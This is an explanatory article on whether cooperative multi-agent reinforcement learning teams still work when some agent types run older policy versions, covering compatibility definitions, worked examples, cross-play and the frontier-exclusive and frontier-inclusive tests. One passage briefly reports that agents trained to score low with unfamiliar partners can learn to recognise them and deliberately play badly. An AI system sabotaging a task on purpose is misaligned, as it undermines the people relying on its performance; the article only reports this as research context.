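# Policy compatibility in cooperative multi-agent learning: do trained teams still work when some members run older policies?

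## Trained teams, policies and versions

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to pursue a shared goal. The agents might be warehouse robots, traffic signals or video game characters. Each follows a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into an action. Training adjusts the policies together until the team performs well. Engineers may later replace some of these policies with newer ones and leave the others in place. Policy compatibility means that the old and new policies still work together, which is not guaranteed even when each set comes from a team that worked.

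### Reward, return and policy

At each time step, a single agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number called the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all random outcomes. The agent is never told which action is right, so it has to learn by trying actions and observing the results.

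In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) give the example of a Mars rover returning to base. The steep route has an equal chance of reaching the base (+10) or going over a cliff (−10), so its expected return is zero. The longer route gives a reward of −1 for each day of travel and has a 0.3 chance of leaving the rover stuck (−3), but its expected return is well above zero. A rover that had tried both routes often enough would learn to take the longer one. Designers often add a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. For the rover, γ = 0.95 can represent a battery with a 5% chance of dying at each step.

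The behaviour of a neural network policy depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, had about 159 million parameters. Changing the parameters gives, strictly speaking, a different policy, even if the network's design stays the same and the agent looks no different from outside.

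### Many agents, one reward

The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by nine ingredients, which fit on one line:

$$\big(I,\ S,\ \{A_i, O_i\}_{i \in I},\ T,\ Z,\ R,\ H,\ \gamma\big)$$

I is the set of agents, and S is the set of states the world can be in. Each agent i has its own actions Aᵢ and its own possible observations Oᵢ. T gives the probability of the next state once all the agents have acted, and Z gives the probability of what they then observe. R is a single reward that the whole team receives. H is the number of steps in an episode, and γ is the discount factor.

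The common reward makes the task cooperative. What makes it hard is that no agent sees everything, and each must act on its own history of observations. A solution is therefore a joint policy, one local policy πᵢ for each agent, and the probability that the team takes a given combination of actions is the product of the local probabilities:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

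Expected return depends on the joint policy, so a drone's policy can be evaluated only once the policies of the rest of the team are specified. This dependence causes most of the problems with partial upgrades. Computing the best joint policy exactly is infeasible for any task of realistic size, because the problem is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that worst-case computation time grows doubly exponentially. Engineers therefore train teams and accept a good joint policy instead of the best one.

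Cooperative agents usually learn their policies through centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to cooperative learning. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information that helps, including the true state of the world, every agent's observations and the other agents' policies. In one common form, a second network, the critic, uses this information to estimate the team's expected return, and the algorithm uses those estimates to update each policy. The critic is not used at execution, when each agent acts on local information alone. Amato remarks that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the paradigm. He takes it to cover any use, during learning, of information or coordination that the agents will lack at execution.

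So the deployed team is a set of separate networks that training has fitted to one another. Unless the designers add a signal that identifies each agent's version, an agent can only infer which version a teammate is running from what the teammate does, if it can see the teammate at all.

### Teammates as part of the environment

From where any one agent stands, its teammates are part of the world it acts in. The simplest case to write down is the one where everybody sees the full state s. If agent i takes action aᵢ, the probability that the world moves to state s′ is

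$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i. T is the task itself and never changes. The product on the right is the teammates, and during training it changes all the time, because they are learning too. Albrecht and colleagues count this non-stationarity among the central difficulties of the field: each agent adapts to the others while the others adapt to it.

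When training ends, the policies freeze and the environment that agent i faces stops changing. If an engineer then replaces one teammate's policy, the terrain, the rules and πᵢ stay the same, but Pᵢ changes. Agent i is now acting in an environment that it may never have encountered in training.

### One policy per type

Large teams seldom have a separate network for every agent. Fu and colleagues (2022, revised 2023), in *Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training*, the paper that put partial upgrades on the agenda for such teams, work with a team of ten: two drones, four vehicles with missiles and four with guns. That makes three agent types, a type being a class of agents with the same abilities, and three policies. Both drones run the same network, each feeding it its own observations. A follow-up, *Prioritized League Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale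 Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (2024), writes the full set for a team with M types as

$$\Pi = \{\pi_{d_1}, \dots, \pi_{d_M}\}$$

and calls it a policy group.

Sharing saves computation because the number of networks no longer grows with the number of agents. It also lets each network learn from the experience of every agent that uses it. However, agents with the same policy tend to behave alike, and some tasks need similar agents to do different things, such as going to two different landmarks. To help agents behave differently, designers can give the network an index that identifies the agent. OpenAI Five used a similar method, in which one network ran all five heroes on the team and received an extra input indicating which hero it was controlling. Albrecht and colleagues warn that the index may not be enough in practice, because a single network can lack the capacity to represent several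 distinct strategies.

Because agents of the same type share a policy, they are upgraded together, so an engineer who updates the drones updates both. With two versions of each of M types, there are 2^M possible teams, two of which are unmixed, so the team of drones and vehicles has six mixed forms. This count leaves out a half-finished rollout in which only one drone has been updated, though such a case is easy to imagine.

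### Where versions come from

Training repeatedly changes the parameters, and a frozen copy of them, which can be made at any point, is called a version, or checkpoint. Berner and colleagues' system published a new version every 32 gradient steps (each a small adjustment of the parameters), so eight versions spanned only a few minutes of a ten-month project. Few of these copies matter individually, but engineers keep some to restart after a failure, to go back when a change turns out badly, or to measure progress. Fu and colleagues call the newest policy, the only one still learning, the frontier policy, and they call earlier frozen copies of it past policies.

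New policy versions also appear because the task changes. The publisher of Dota 2 kept revising the game, and OpenAI moved its system to a new release eight days before the match against the world champions. Over ten months of training, the developers used a procedure they called surgery more than twenty times to change the network or its environment without restarting training from scratch.

Researchers routinely compare checkpoints, but they normally replace the whole player. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, entered three snapshots of their system AlphaStar on the public ladder of the strategy game StarCraft II. The first, which had only learned to imitate human games, ranked above 84% of human players. After 27 days of reinforcement learning the system was in the top 0.5%, and after 44 days it ranked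 above 99.8% of players. These results are good evidence that the later versions were stronger, but they don't show how a team would perform with some members from day 27 and others from day 44. The experiment could not have tested this, because a single AlphaStar policy controls an entire army.

### The policy version iteration problem

A team with several types of agent can end up running policies of different versions, which Fu and colleagues call the policy version iteration problem. For example, the operators of a deployed team of airborne and ground agents may find that the airborne agents misbehave in some situation while the ground agents work acceptably. The engineers train further and obtain a better airborne policy. Upgrading only the airborne agents is cheaper than reinstalling everything, so the ground agents keep their old policy. They now work with partners whose behaviour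 may differ from anything in their training. The new airborne policy has much the same problem if it was trained alongside newer ground agents.

Operators may upgrade only part of a system because of cost or because they can't easily update all of it. Military robots may be unable to receive updates over the air, and the devices that run traffic or communication networks may be impossible to stop to install new software.

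Where all the policies sit on one server, copying three files takes barely more effort than copying one, so it makes sense to replace the whole policy group and avoid the problem. These two reasons matter more where the hardware is scattered, is out of reach, or has to keep running. There, a team can end up mixed without anyone planning it. Even a full upgrade creates a mixed team if the devices receive it one after another, and the mixture may last until the slowest device is updated. Fu and colleagues studied how much harm this does with two tests, one that leaves a single type on an old version and one that moves a single type to the new version.

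*Prioritized League Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* lists the version problem among the issues it covers and at one point shortens it to "policy iteration". The name is unfortunate because it already refers to a classical algorithm, unrelated to upgrades, that alternates between estimating a policy's value and using the estimate to improve the policy. Readers who search the literature for the term should expect to find far more about the algorithm.

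### Old opponents and stale data

Old policies turn up in two other places in reinforcement learning, and both are easy to mistake for this one.

Some trained teams face older policies as opponents. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. Berner and colleagues did this to prevent strategy collapse, their term for when an agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor forgets how to handle other opponents. AlphaStar also trained against a large pool that included its own earlier copies, partly to avoid cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But in OpenAI Five, all five heroes on a side ran identical parameters, so teammates never differed in version. An old version that cannot cope with a new tactic lets the learner win if it is an opponent, but makes the team lose if it is a teammate. OpenAI's sampling scheme also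 gradually stopped choosing opponents that lost too easily. Robustness to past opponents is therefore poor evidence of compatibility with past teammates.

The other case concerns training data. Large systems generate experience on some machines and update the policy on others, so the policy that produced a record of play is slightly out of date by the time the record reaches the learner. Berner and colleagues define the staleness of data as M − N, where version N generated it and version M is now learning from it. Early in their project the data could be hours old, and the updates from it were often useless or destructive. Adding about eight versions of staleness slowed training significantly, and in the final design they aimed for staleness between 0 and 1.

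The same issue arises in training language models. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) defines policy lag as the age, in updates, of the snapshot that generated a record. *DORA* (2026) caps the gap between the version that generated the data and the version in training at K. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) varied only the maximum lag allowed and found that a larger maximum slows early learning.

Stale data is a problem for the learner only during training, and reweighting can partly correct it. If the system has stored the probability μ(a | h) with which the old policy chose action a after history h, the learner can weight that action by π(a | h)/μ(a | h), where π is the current policy, so that an action the current policy would choose twice as often counts double. Reweighting can't help a mixed team, because the old policy is acting in the same episode as the new one and its actions affect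 the return the team receives.

The two problems overlap in multi-agent methods that keep a buffer of past experience and learn from it repeatedly, because that experience contains the other agents' past behaviour. Albrecht and colleagues describe two agents learning chess. The first has a weak opening that succeeds only because the second has not yet found the reply. Once the second finds it, the first agent's old victories are still in the buffer, so it may go on learning from them and playing the opening. The usual advice is to discard such records sooner or correct for them, which is sound if every agent will run its newest policy from then on. But if some teammates will still run an old version after deployment, the learner needs experience of playing beside that version.

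## What it means for two versions to be compatible

Compatibility is a relation between two versions, but only whole teams have scores, so a definition has to start from the score of a mixed team. Let D be the set of agent types in the team, and let S be the types that run the new version while the others run the old one. The team's expected score is

$$J(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G \;\big|\; \text{types in } S \text{ run } \pi^{\text{new}},\ \text{types in } D \setminus S \text{ run } \pi^{\text{old}}\,\big]$$

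where G is the return of one episode, or simply 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. J(∅) is then the score of the unmixed old team, and J(D) is the score of the unmixed new one.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines policies as compatible if they achieve a high return together, however they do it. This definition leaves open what counts as high. A win rate of 0.7 would be good for a mixture of two weak teams but poor for a mixture of two strong ones, so J(S) is hard to interpret without a baseline.

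### Three baselines

An operator who is about to upgrade only the drones will first ask whether this could make the team worse. The upgrade does harm if the score with the new drones, J(S), is lower than the all-old score, J(∅). This standard is lenient when the old team was poor, because the score of a team that almost never wins can't fall much further.

The all-new score answers a different question: how much of the improvement does the operator give up by not upgrading everyone? The loss is J(D) − J(S), and the share of the gain that the partial upgrade delivers is

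$$\frac{J(S) - J(\varnothing)}{J(D) - J(\varnothing)}$$

The share becomes erratic when the two unmixed teams score nearly the same, because the denominator is then close to zero. A mixed team can also fall short of the all-new score simply because some of its members are still worse at their jobs.

The third baseline is the score the mixed team would get if its members contributed independently, so that replacing one member changed only that member's contribution. Statisticians call such a prediction a null model. Comparing the team's actual score with this baseline tests whether the versions clash. Researchers can measure the other two baselines by running a team, but they have to calculate this one from an assumption about how individual contributions combine. If that assumption is wrong, the comparison can indicate a clash where none exists.

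### Two worked examples

Two agents each pull a lever without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. Lever A pays 0.8 and lever B pays 1.0. The old team always pulls A and the new team always pulls B. If an engineer upgrades one agent, the pair pulls one of each and scores 0. (The game is a variation on one that Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used, with ten levers that look alike and pay 1 point each.)

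Suppose instead that two agents each do their own part of a job, neither can affect the other's part, and the team succeeds only if both parts succeed. An old agent succeeds with probability 0.7 and a new one always succeeds. The old team scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the mixed team 0.7, and the new team 1.0.

| | All-old | Mixed | All-new | Midpoint of all-old and all-new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever game | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
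| Two-part job | 0.49 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.745 |

In the lever game, the mixed team scores zero, far below both unmixed teams, so the policies are incompatible by every baseline. Individual skill can't explain the score, because each agent does exactly what worked in its own team.

In the two-part job, upgrading one of the two agents raises the score from 0.49 to 0.7, which is 41% of the gain from upgrading both. The mixed team's score is 0.045 below 0.745, the average of the two unmixed teams' scores. Anyone using that average as the null model would report a slight incompatibility, even though the agents don't interact at all and the shortfall comes from multiplying their scores.

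The error grows with team size. If five of ten such agents are upgraded, the mixed team scores 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The all-old and all-new teams score 0.03 and 1.0, so the straight line between them gives 0.51 at the midpoint. By that comparison, the agents seem to clash seriously, even though they act independently.

The straight line can also err the other way, by suggesting synergy where there is none. In a search for a lost hiker, two agents might have the same success rates as before (0.7 for the old policy and 1 for the new), with only one of them needing to find him. The old team then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, and both the mixed and the new team always succeed. The mixed team beats the midpoint of 0.955 only because a second good searcher adds nothing. The straight line is the right null model when contributions add up, as when two robots deliver parcels on separate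 routes and the score is the number of parcels delivered.

If all parts of a job must succeed independently, there is a check that doesn't require knowing how good each agent is. For two agents,

$$J(\{1\}) \times J(\{2\}) = J(\varnothing) \times J(\{1,2\})$$

The check compares the product of the two mixed teams' scores with the product of the all-old and all-new teams' scores. One mixed team has only agent 1 upgraded, and the other has only agent 2 upgraded. The two-part job passes because the products are equal (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 × 1.0). The lever game fails because the product is 0 for the mixed teams and 0.8 for the unmixed teams.

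Researchers often use the straight line without calling it a null model. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) groups training partners by how well they work together, which it measures by dividing the summed scores of the two mixed pairs by those of the two unmixed pairs. The lever game gets 0 on this measure and the two-part job gets 1.4/1.49, or 0.94. The measure is fine for sorting partners into groups, but when one version is better than the other, a value slightly under 1 is not evidence of a clash.

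Many real tasks fit none of these models. A drone that repairs a vehicle changes what the vehicle can accomplish, so it isn't clear what would count as an independent contribution. For such a team, it seems safer to report J(S) alongside both unmixed scores and avoid concluding much from a small gap between J(S) and their midpoint.

### A definition with a tolerance

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies (LIPO)*, put the comparison into a formal definition. Take two joint policies, π_A and π_B, each trained as a team. The self-play return of π_B is what its members achieve with one another, and π_A is compatible with π_B, up to a tolerance ε, if

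$$J_{\text{mixed}}(\pi_A, \pi_B) \;\geq\; (1-\varepsilon)\, J_{\text{self-play}}(\pi_B)$$

With ε = 0.1, a mixed team's return may be up to a tenth lower than that of π_B's own team. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) restates the condition without tolerance, so the mixed return must be at least as high as the self-play return.

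When both versions come from one team, the definition reduces to one of the first two baselines, depending on which version is π_B. If π_B is the old version, the mixed team must roughly match the all-old score; if π_B is the new version, it must roughly match the all-new score. In the two-part job, the mixed team scores 0.7, which at ε = 0.1 meets the old version's threshold of 0.441 but not the new version's threshold of 0.9. In the lever game, the mixed team fails both tests at any tolerance below 1. A claim that two versions are compatible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which one is the reference.

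Charakorn and colleagues had a different use in mind. They wanted a varied set of partners for training adaptable agents, so they looked for policies that were good in their own team and bad in each other's. Their method trains each joint policy to maximise

$$J_{\text{self-play}}(\pi_A) - \lambda \max_{\pi_B} J_{\text{mixed}}(\pi_A, \pi_B)$$

where π_B ranges over the other joint policies in the set and λ sets how much weight incompatibility gets. In *n-LIPO* (2025), Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul extended the method from pairs to larger teams. Someone upgrading a deployed team wants the opposite result, but the quantity to measure is the same.

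### What a drop in score proves

Charakorn and colleagues could use incompatibility to produce variety because of a theorem that incompatible policies are never similar. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, extended it to groups of teammates. Keep some agents fixed and call their policy π_fix. Their teammates first run π and then, after a swap, π′. Yuan and colleagues measure how far the two sets of teammates differ by

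$$d(\pi', \pi) = \max_{\tau} \left|\, 1 - \prod_{t} \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)} \,\right|$$

where τ is a complete record of an episode, and aₜ and hₜ are the teammates' action and history at step t. The two sets are ε-similar if d is at most ε.

The product has a simple meaning. The probability of an episode is the product of the fixed agents' choices, the teammates' choices and the environment's responses. The swap changes only the teammates' choices, so everything else cancels, and the product is the factor by which the swap makes that episode more or less likely. The new expected return is therefore the old one with each episode reweighted by its factor. If the teammates are ε-similar, every factor lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Provided that returns are never negative, it follows that

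$$(1-\varepsilon)\, J(\pi_{\text{fix}}, \pi) \;\leq\; J(\pi_{\text{fix}}, \pi') \;\leq\; (1+\varepsilon)\, J(\pi_{\text{fix}}, \pi)$$

Therefore, if the score falls below (1 − ε) times what it was, the two sets of teammates are not ε-similar. Equivalently, d is at least 1 minus the ratio of the new score to the old. In the lever game, swapping one of the new agents for an old one lowers the score from 1.0 to 0, so d is at least 1. In the two-part job, the same swap lowers it from 1.0 to 0.7, so d is at least 0.3.

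The corollary is sound, but it shows only that the teammates behave differently, not what the difference is. In the lever game they follow different conventions, whereas in the two-part job one of them is simply less reliable. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, similarly note that a mixed team may score low because its members' conventions clash, or because their policies are brittle and fail at the slightest departure from what they met in training. A low score may even come from sabotage, because when training rewards a low mixed score, as LIPO's does, agents can learn to recognise an unfamiliar partner and play badly on purpose. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) calls the recognition signals handshakes and notes that such agents may still have much the same conventions. Ordinary training doesn't reward failure with old versions,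 so sabotage is an unlikely explanation for a failed upgrade, but brittleness remains a plausible one.

Small differences at each step can also produce a large d, because they multiply over an episode. Suppose that at each of 100 steps some action is 1% more likely under π′ than under π. An episode made up of those actions is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely under π′, so d is at least 1.7. By this standard, nearly any two versions of a policy for a long task are dissimilar.

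That also limits the theorem as a safety guarantee. An engineer could in principle keep each update so close to the old policy that no mixture of old and new policies could fail, but the upper bound would then limit improvement too. With ε = 0.05 in a team of two, upgrading both agents one after the other can raise the score by at most a factor of 1.05², so a team at 0.8 could reach at most about 0.88.

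Teammates can behave differently without causing a drop in performance. Cui and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at some point while walking. Each possible moment gives a different version of the robot, but the difference doesn't affect a partner helping it carry a sofa. Charakorn and colleagues likewise allow that different behaviours can be fully compatible, and they added a separate term to their training objective to capture such variety.

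The converse does have some support as a tendency, though. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes an experiment that tested 30 models, ten from each of three training algorithms, in all 900 pairings, with 10,000 games per pairing. Pairs scored higher the more the test partner resembled the agent's training partner, and the linear correlation was strong. The experiment used a different measure of similarity from Yuan and colleagues' d, and its models came from separate training runs. The result still makes behavioural distance a reasonable warning sign for a new version, but a particular mixture has to be run to find out whether it works.

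### Cross-play, zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Most of the research on mixed teams concerns partners who have never met. Its usual measurement is cross-play, which pairs agents from independent training runs. For two agents and two runs, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the score as

$$\text{cross-play score} = \frac{J(a_1, b_2) + J(b_1, a_2)}{2}$$

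where a₁ and a₂ are the policies that one run produced for the first and second places in the team, and b₁ and b₂ are those from the other run. Put an old version and a new version in place of the two runs, and this is the average of J({1}) and J({2}). In larger teams the two measurements come apart. The general form of cross-play fills each place from a different run, so no two members have trained together, while a partial upgrade usually leaves some members beside teammates they know.

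The more important difference is where the policies come from. Benintendi and colleagues use the example of two players who must pick the same card out of five without talking. One training run may settle on green and another, independently, on purple. A later version of a policy, by contrast, starts with the earlier version's behavior and develops from there. In the game with ten equal levers, two separate runs would agree one time in ten, but two late checkpoints of a single run would almost certainly agree, because neither agent has an incentive to switch from a lever that already earns the full reward.

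Good version compatibility can therefore coexist with very poor cross-play, and the reverse is also possible. If every run learned to pull lever A and later switched to the better lever B, agents from different finished teams would work perfectly together but fail to coordinate with earlier versions from their own runs that still pulled lever A.

Cross-play results are still a useful comparison. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) reports scores for teams that mix members trained by different algorithms. On the 10v11 task, teams trained with the algorithms VDN and QMIX scored 19.87 and 19.88, and mixed teams scored 18.98, a loss of only about 5%. Weaker members probably don't explain the loss, because the unmixed teams were equally good. Mixed teams did worse than unmixed ones on most tasks, often by more than 5%.

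Cross-play usually measures zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues frame this as a problem for designers who can't consult each other, such as firms whose autonomous cars will meet on the road. The designers need a learning rule that, if they all adopt it, lets their separately trained agents work together the first time they meet. The agents' policies are fixed before they meet, and each agent can assume that its partner was also built for such meetings. Loo and colleagues note that later work also applies the term to coordination with people and with partners trained by other methods.

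Compatibility between versions is close to the problem of ad hoc teamwork. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka et al., 2010) introduced ad hoc teamwork as collaboration with unfamiliar teammates without coordination in advance. An ad hoc agent must be ready for many types of teammate, including ones that make no effort to accommodate it. It typically works out what its teammates can do while interacting with them.

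An engineer planning a partial upgrade has an advantage over all these designers because the old policy is on file. The engineer can train the new policy with it, test the exact mix of old and new policies before installing anything, and keep an arbitrary convention because the old version uses it. But the old policy was frozen before the new one existed, so the upgraded teammate may behave unlike any partner it trained with. Any adaptation has to come from the new version, unless the old one was already trained to handle partners that change.

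### Which agent to upgrade first

Sriraman and colleagues study games in which either agent can take either role, so J(π, π′) = J(π′, π). They point out that any two-agent game can be given this property by assigning the roles at random and telling each policy which one it has. That works in a simulator, but a drone can't be assigned a truck's role. In a team with distinct types of agent, such as drones and trucks, upgrading only the drones produces a different mixed team from upgrading only the trucks, and one may work while the other fails.

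In a signalling game from Ni and colleagues, for example, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals, A, B, C or D. Bob guesses the number, earning +1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, and then learns the answer. An episode has 16 rounds. Suppose that the old versions of Alice and Bob use A, B, C and D for 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that the new Alice swaps two signals, using C for 2 and B for 3. The old Bob knows only the old code. The new Bob starts with the new code but switches to the old one as soon as an answer contradicts the new code.

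Both unmixed teams score 16. If the operator upgrades only Alice, the old Bob is right about 1 and 4 and wrong about 2 and 3, so the expected score is 0. If the operator upgrades only Bob, he makes one mistake, the first time a 2 or a 3 comes up, and the team scores 14. The safe order is to upgrade Bob, the receiver, before Alice, the sender. Cross-play would average the two mixed teams' scores to 7, which hides the effect of upgrade order. In the much larger team studied in *Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training*, the damage also depended on which type of agent ran the old policy.

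### Chains of versions

Versions 1 and 3 of a policy may not work together even if each works with version 2. Sriraman and colleagues treat a convention as a set of policies, and these sets can overlap because an adaptive policy can follow more than one convention. Such a policy may be compatible with two others that share no convention with each other.

In a ten-round lever game, a pair of players scores 0.1 for each round in which both pull the same lever. Version 1 always pulls A. Version 2 pulls A in the first round, then copies its partner's previous choice. Version 3 always pulls B. Each version scores 1.0 with a copy of itself. Versions 1 and 2 also score 1.0 together, and versions 2 and 3 score 0.9 because they fail to match only in the first round. Each upgrade therefore passes a compatibility test that tolerates a 10% drop in score, but versions 1 and 3 score 0 together.

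Neighbouring versions can be compatible while distant ones are not, even if no version adapts to its partner. For example, two agents might have to meet on a road one kilometre long, with a score of 1 minus the distance between them in kilometres. The first release waits at one end, and each later release waits 100 metres further along. Neighbouring releases then score 0.9, but the first and eleventh wait at opposite ends and score 0.

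Testing each release against its predecessor is therefore not enough if some devices skip updates. The number of combinations grows quickly. With three types of agent and ten stored versions, there are 1,000 possible teams, of which 10 use a single version, 270 mix two versions and 720 use a different version for each type.

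## The frontier-exclusive and frontier-inclusive tests

*Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training* measures compatibility with two tests. Each test gives one randomly chosen type of agent a different policy version from the rest of the team and records how often the mixed team wins. The tests differ only in whether that type runs the older or the newer version.

### Running the tests

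Both tests follow the same steps:

1. Freeze the frontier policy group when training ends, so that no agent learns during the test.
2. Choose a past policy group with a known Ω, the win rate it achieves as a whole team.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one agent type at random. Every type is equally likely, however many agents it has.
4. Assign the versions. In the frontier-exclusive test, the drawn type runs its past policy and all other types run their frontier policies. In the frontier-inclusive test, the drawn type runs its frontier policy and all other types run their past policies.
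5. Play the episode and record a win or a loss.
6. Average the results over all episodes (Fu and colleagues use 160) and compare this win rate with the past group's Ω.

Both names describe whether the drawn type is on the frontier. The frontier-exclusive test excludes only that type from the frontier, so most types are new. The frontier-inclusive test includes only that type, so most types are old. The names are easy to reverse because "frontier-exclusive" could also suggest a team with only frontier policies, or one with none.

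The frontier-exclusive test measures how well a majority of agents running new policies works with a minority running old ones. This resembles a nearly finished upgrade in which one type of device couldn't take the new software. The frontier-inclusive test measures how well a minority running new policies works with a majority running old ones, as when an upgrade has just begun. An operator would create this mixture by replacing only a faulty airborne policy in a team with several types of ground agent.

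Write Jₖ(S) for the mixed team's score J(S) when the old version is past group k, S again being the types on the new version. With M types in the full set D, the expected scores on the two tests are

$$\text{Exclusive}_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{d \in D} J_k(D \setminus \{d\}) \qquad\qquad \text{Inclusive}_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{d \in D} J_k(\{d\})$$

The past group's Ω is the all-old baseline, Jₖ(∅), so an engineer who compares a test score with Ω still has to measure the all-new score, J(D), separately.

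The choice of past group also matters. If the old team was poor, the all-old baseline is easy to beat, so beating it reveals little about compatibility. A low frontier-inclusive score would be just as uninformative, because most of the team would be weak whether or not the versions were compatible. A past group that was already fairly good gives a more useful comparison.

### Which mixed teams the tests cover

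Of the 2^M − 2 mixed teams possible with a given past group, each test covers M, one for each type it can draw.

| Agent types | Mixed teams | Covered by the two tests | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 62 | 12 | 50 |

With only two agent types, the two tests are the same. Leaving the drones on the old policy is the same as upgrading only the trucks, so both tests average results from the same two teams. Any difference between their results is due to chance, and neither policy version is used by a majority of types.

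The two tests give the best coverage when a team has three types. The frontier-exclusive test covers the three teams with one old type, and the frontier-inclusive test covers the three with one new type. Together, these are all the possible mixtures of the frontier with a given past group. Fu and colleagues tested a team with three types, so they missed none of these mixtures, but they did not test teams that combine three versions.

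With four or more types, the two tests don't cover every mixed team. With four, they miss the six teams that have two old types and two new ones, and these can fail even if all the others work. Suppose a rescue team has four robots, each of a different type, and succeeds if at least three of them go to the same meeting point. The old policies choose the north gate and the new ones choose the south gate. If one robot differs from the rest, the other three still meet, so all eight teams in the tests score 1.0. A team with two old and two new policies scores 0. Both tests would give a perfect result, yet any rollout that upgrades one type at a time has to pass through such a team.

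### Majorities of types and of agents

"Majority" and "minority" refer here to types, and a type can have any number of agents. In Fu and colleagues' team of ten, the drawn type has either two or four agents, so it is a minority whether we count types or agents.

It makes a large difference in the 66-agent task from *Prioritized League Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, where each team has 6 drones, 12 missile vehicles and 48 gun vehicles. If a frontier-exclusive test drew the gun vehicles, 48 of the 66 agents (73%) would run the old policy. That would happen in a third of the episodes, even though the test is meant to examine teams in which most agents run the new policy. The average doesn't show this, because the expected share of agents on the drawn type's version is always 1/M, which here is a minority of 22 agents out of 66.

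Drawing types in proportion to their numbers instead would select the drones in only 9% of episodes, even though they are the only agents in that task that can repair others. According to the same paper, the essential types in a team are usually the least numerous. The number of agents of a type is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and reporting a separate score for each type seems better than looking for the right weights.

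### What the average hides

A hypothetical warehouse team has pickers, carriers and packers, and its score is the share of shifts in which it ships every order on time. The figures in this example are invented.

| Types on the new policy | Where the score enters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | All-old baseline (Ω) | 0.60 |
| Pickers | Frontier-inclusive | 0.45 |
| Carriers | Frontier-inclusive | 0.66 |
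| Packers | Frontier-inclusive | 0.63 |
| Carriers and packers | Frontier-exclusive | 0.30 |
| Pickers and packers | Frontier-exclusive | 0.88 |
| Pickers and carriers | Frontier-exclusive | 0.86 |
| All | All-new baseline | 0.90 |

When every type except the pickers is upgraded, the score falls to 0.30, half what it was before the upgrade. The frontier-exclusive test averages this with 0.88 and 0.86 to give 0.68, which is above the Ω of 0.60 and makes upgrading most of the team look safe. Two of the three single upgrades help, but the frontier-inclusive average of 0.58 makes upgrading a single type look slightly harmful.

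Someone planning the rollout would want to know the order in which to upgrade. The table of eight scores can be used to compare orders, but the averages of 0.68 and 0.58 can't. Upgrading the carriers, then the pickers, then the packers raises the score at every step, from 0.60 to 0.66, 0.86 and 0.90. Upgrading the packers second and the pickers last makes the score drop to 0.30 after the second step.

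Scoring each type separately requires no extra episodes, because the tester already knows which type was drawn for each episode. Fu and colleagues report some results by type, and the follow-up on larger teams tracks a separate win rate during training for each type it replaces.

### How precise the win rates are

If a team wins each episode independently with probability p, its measured win rate over n episodes has a standard error of

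$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true rate lies within about two standard errors of the measured rate in 95% of cases. For 160 episodes and p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.04, so the margin is roughly ±8 percentage points. At p = 0.9, it is about ±5 points. The formula fails at the extremes. It gives a margin of zero for a team that won all 160 episodes, although such a team could still lose nearly 2% of the time.

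Ω is also a measured win rate, so the difference between a test score and Ω has a wider margin of error than the score alone. If both come from 160 episodes and are near 0.5, that margin is about ±11 points. The warehouse team's frontier-exclusive score was 8 points above its Ω, which could easily be chance at this sample size.

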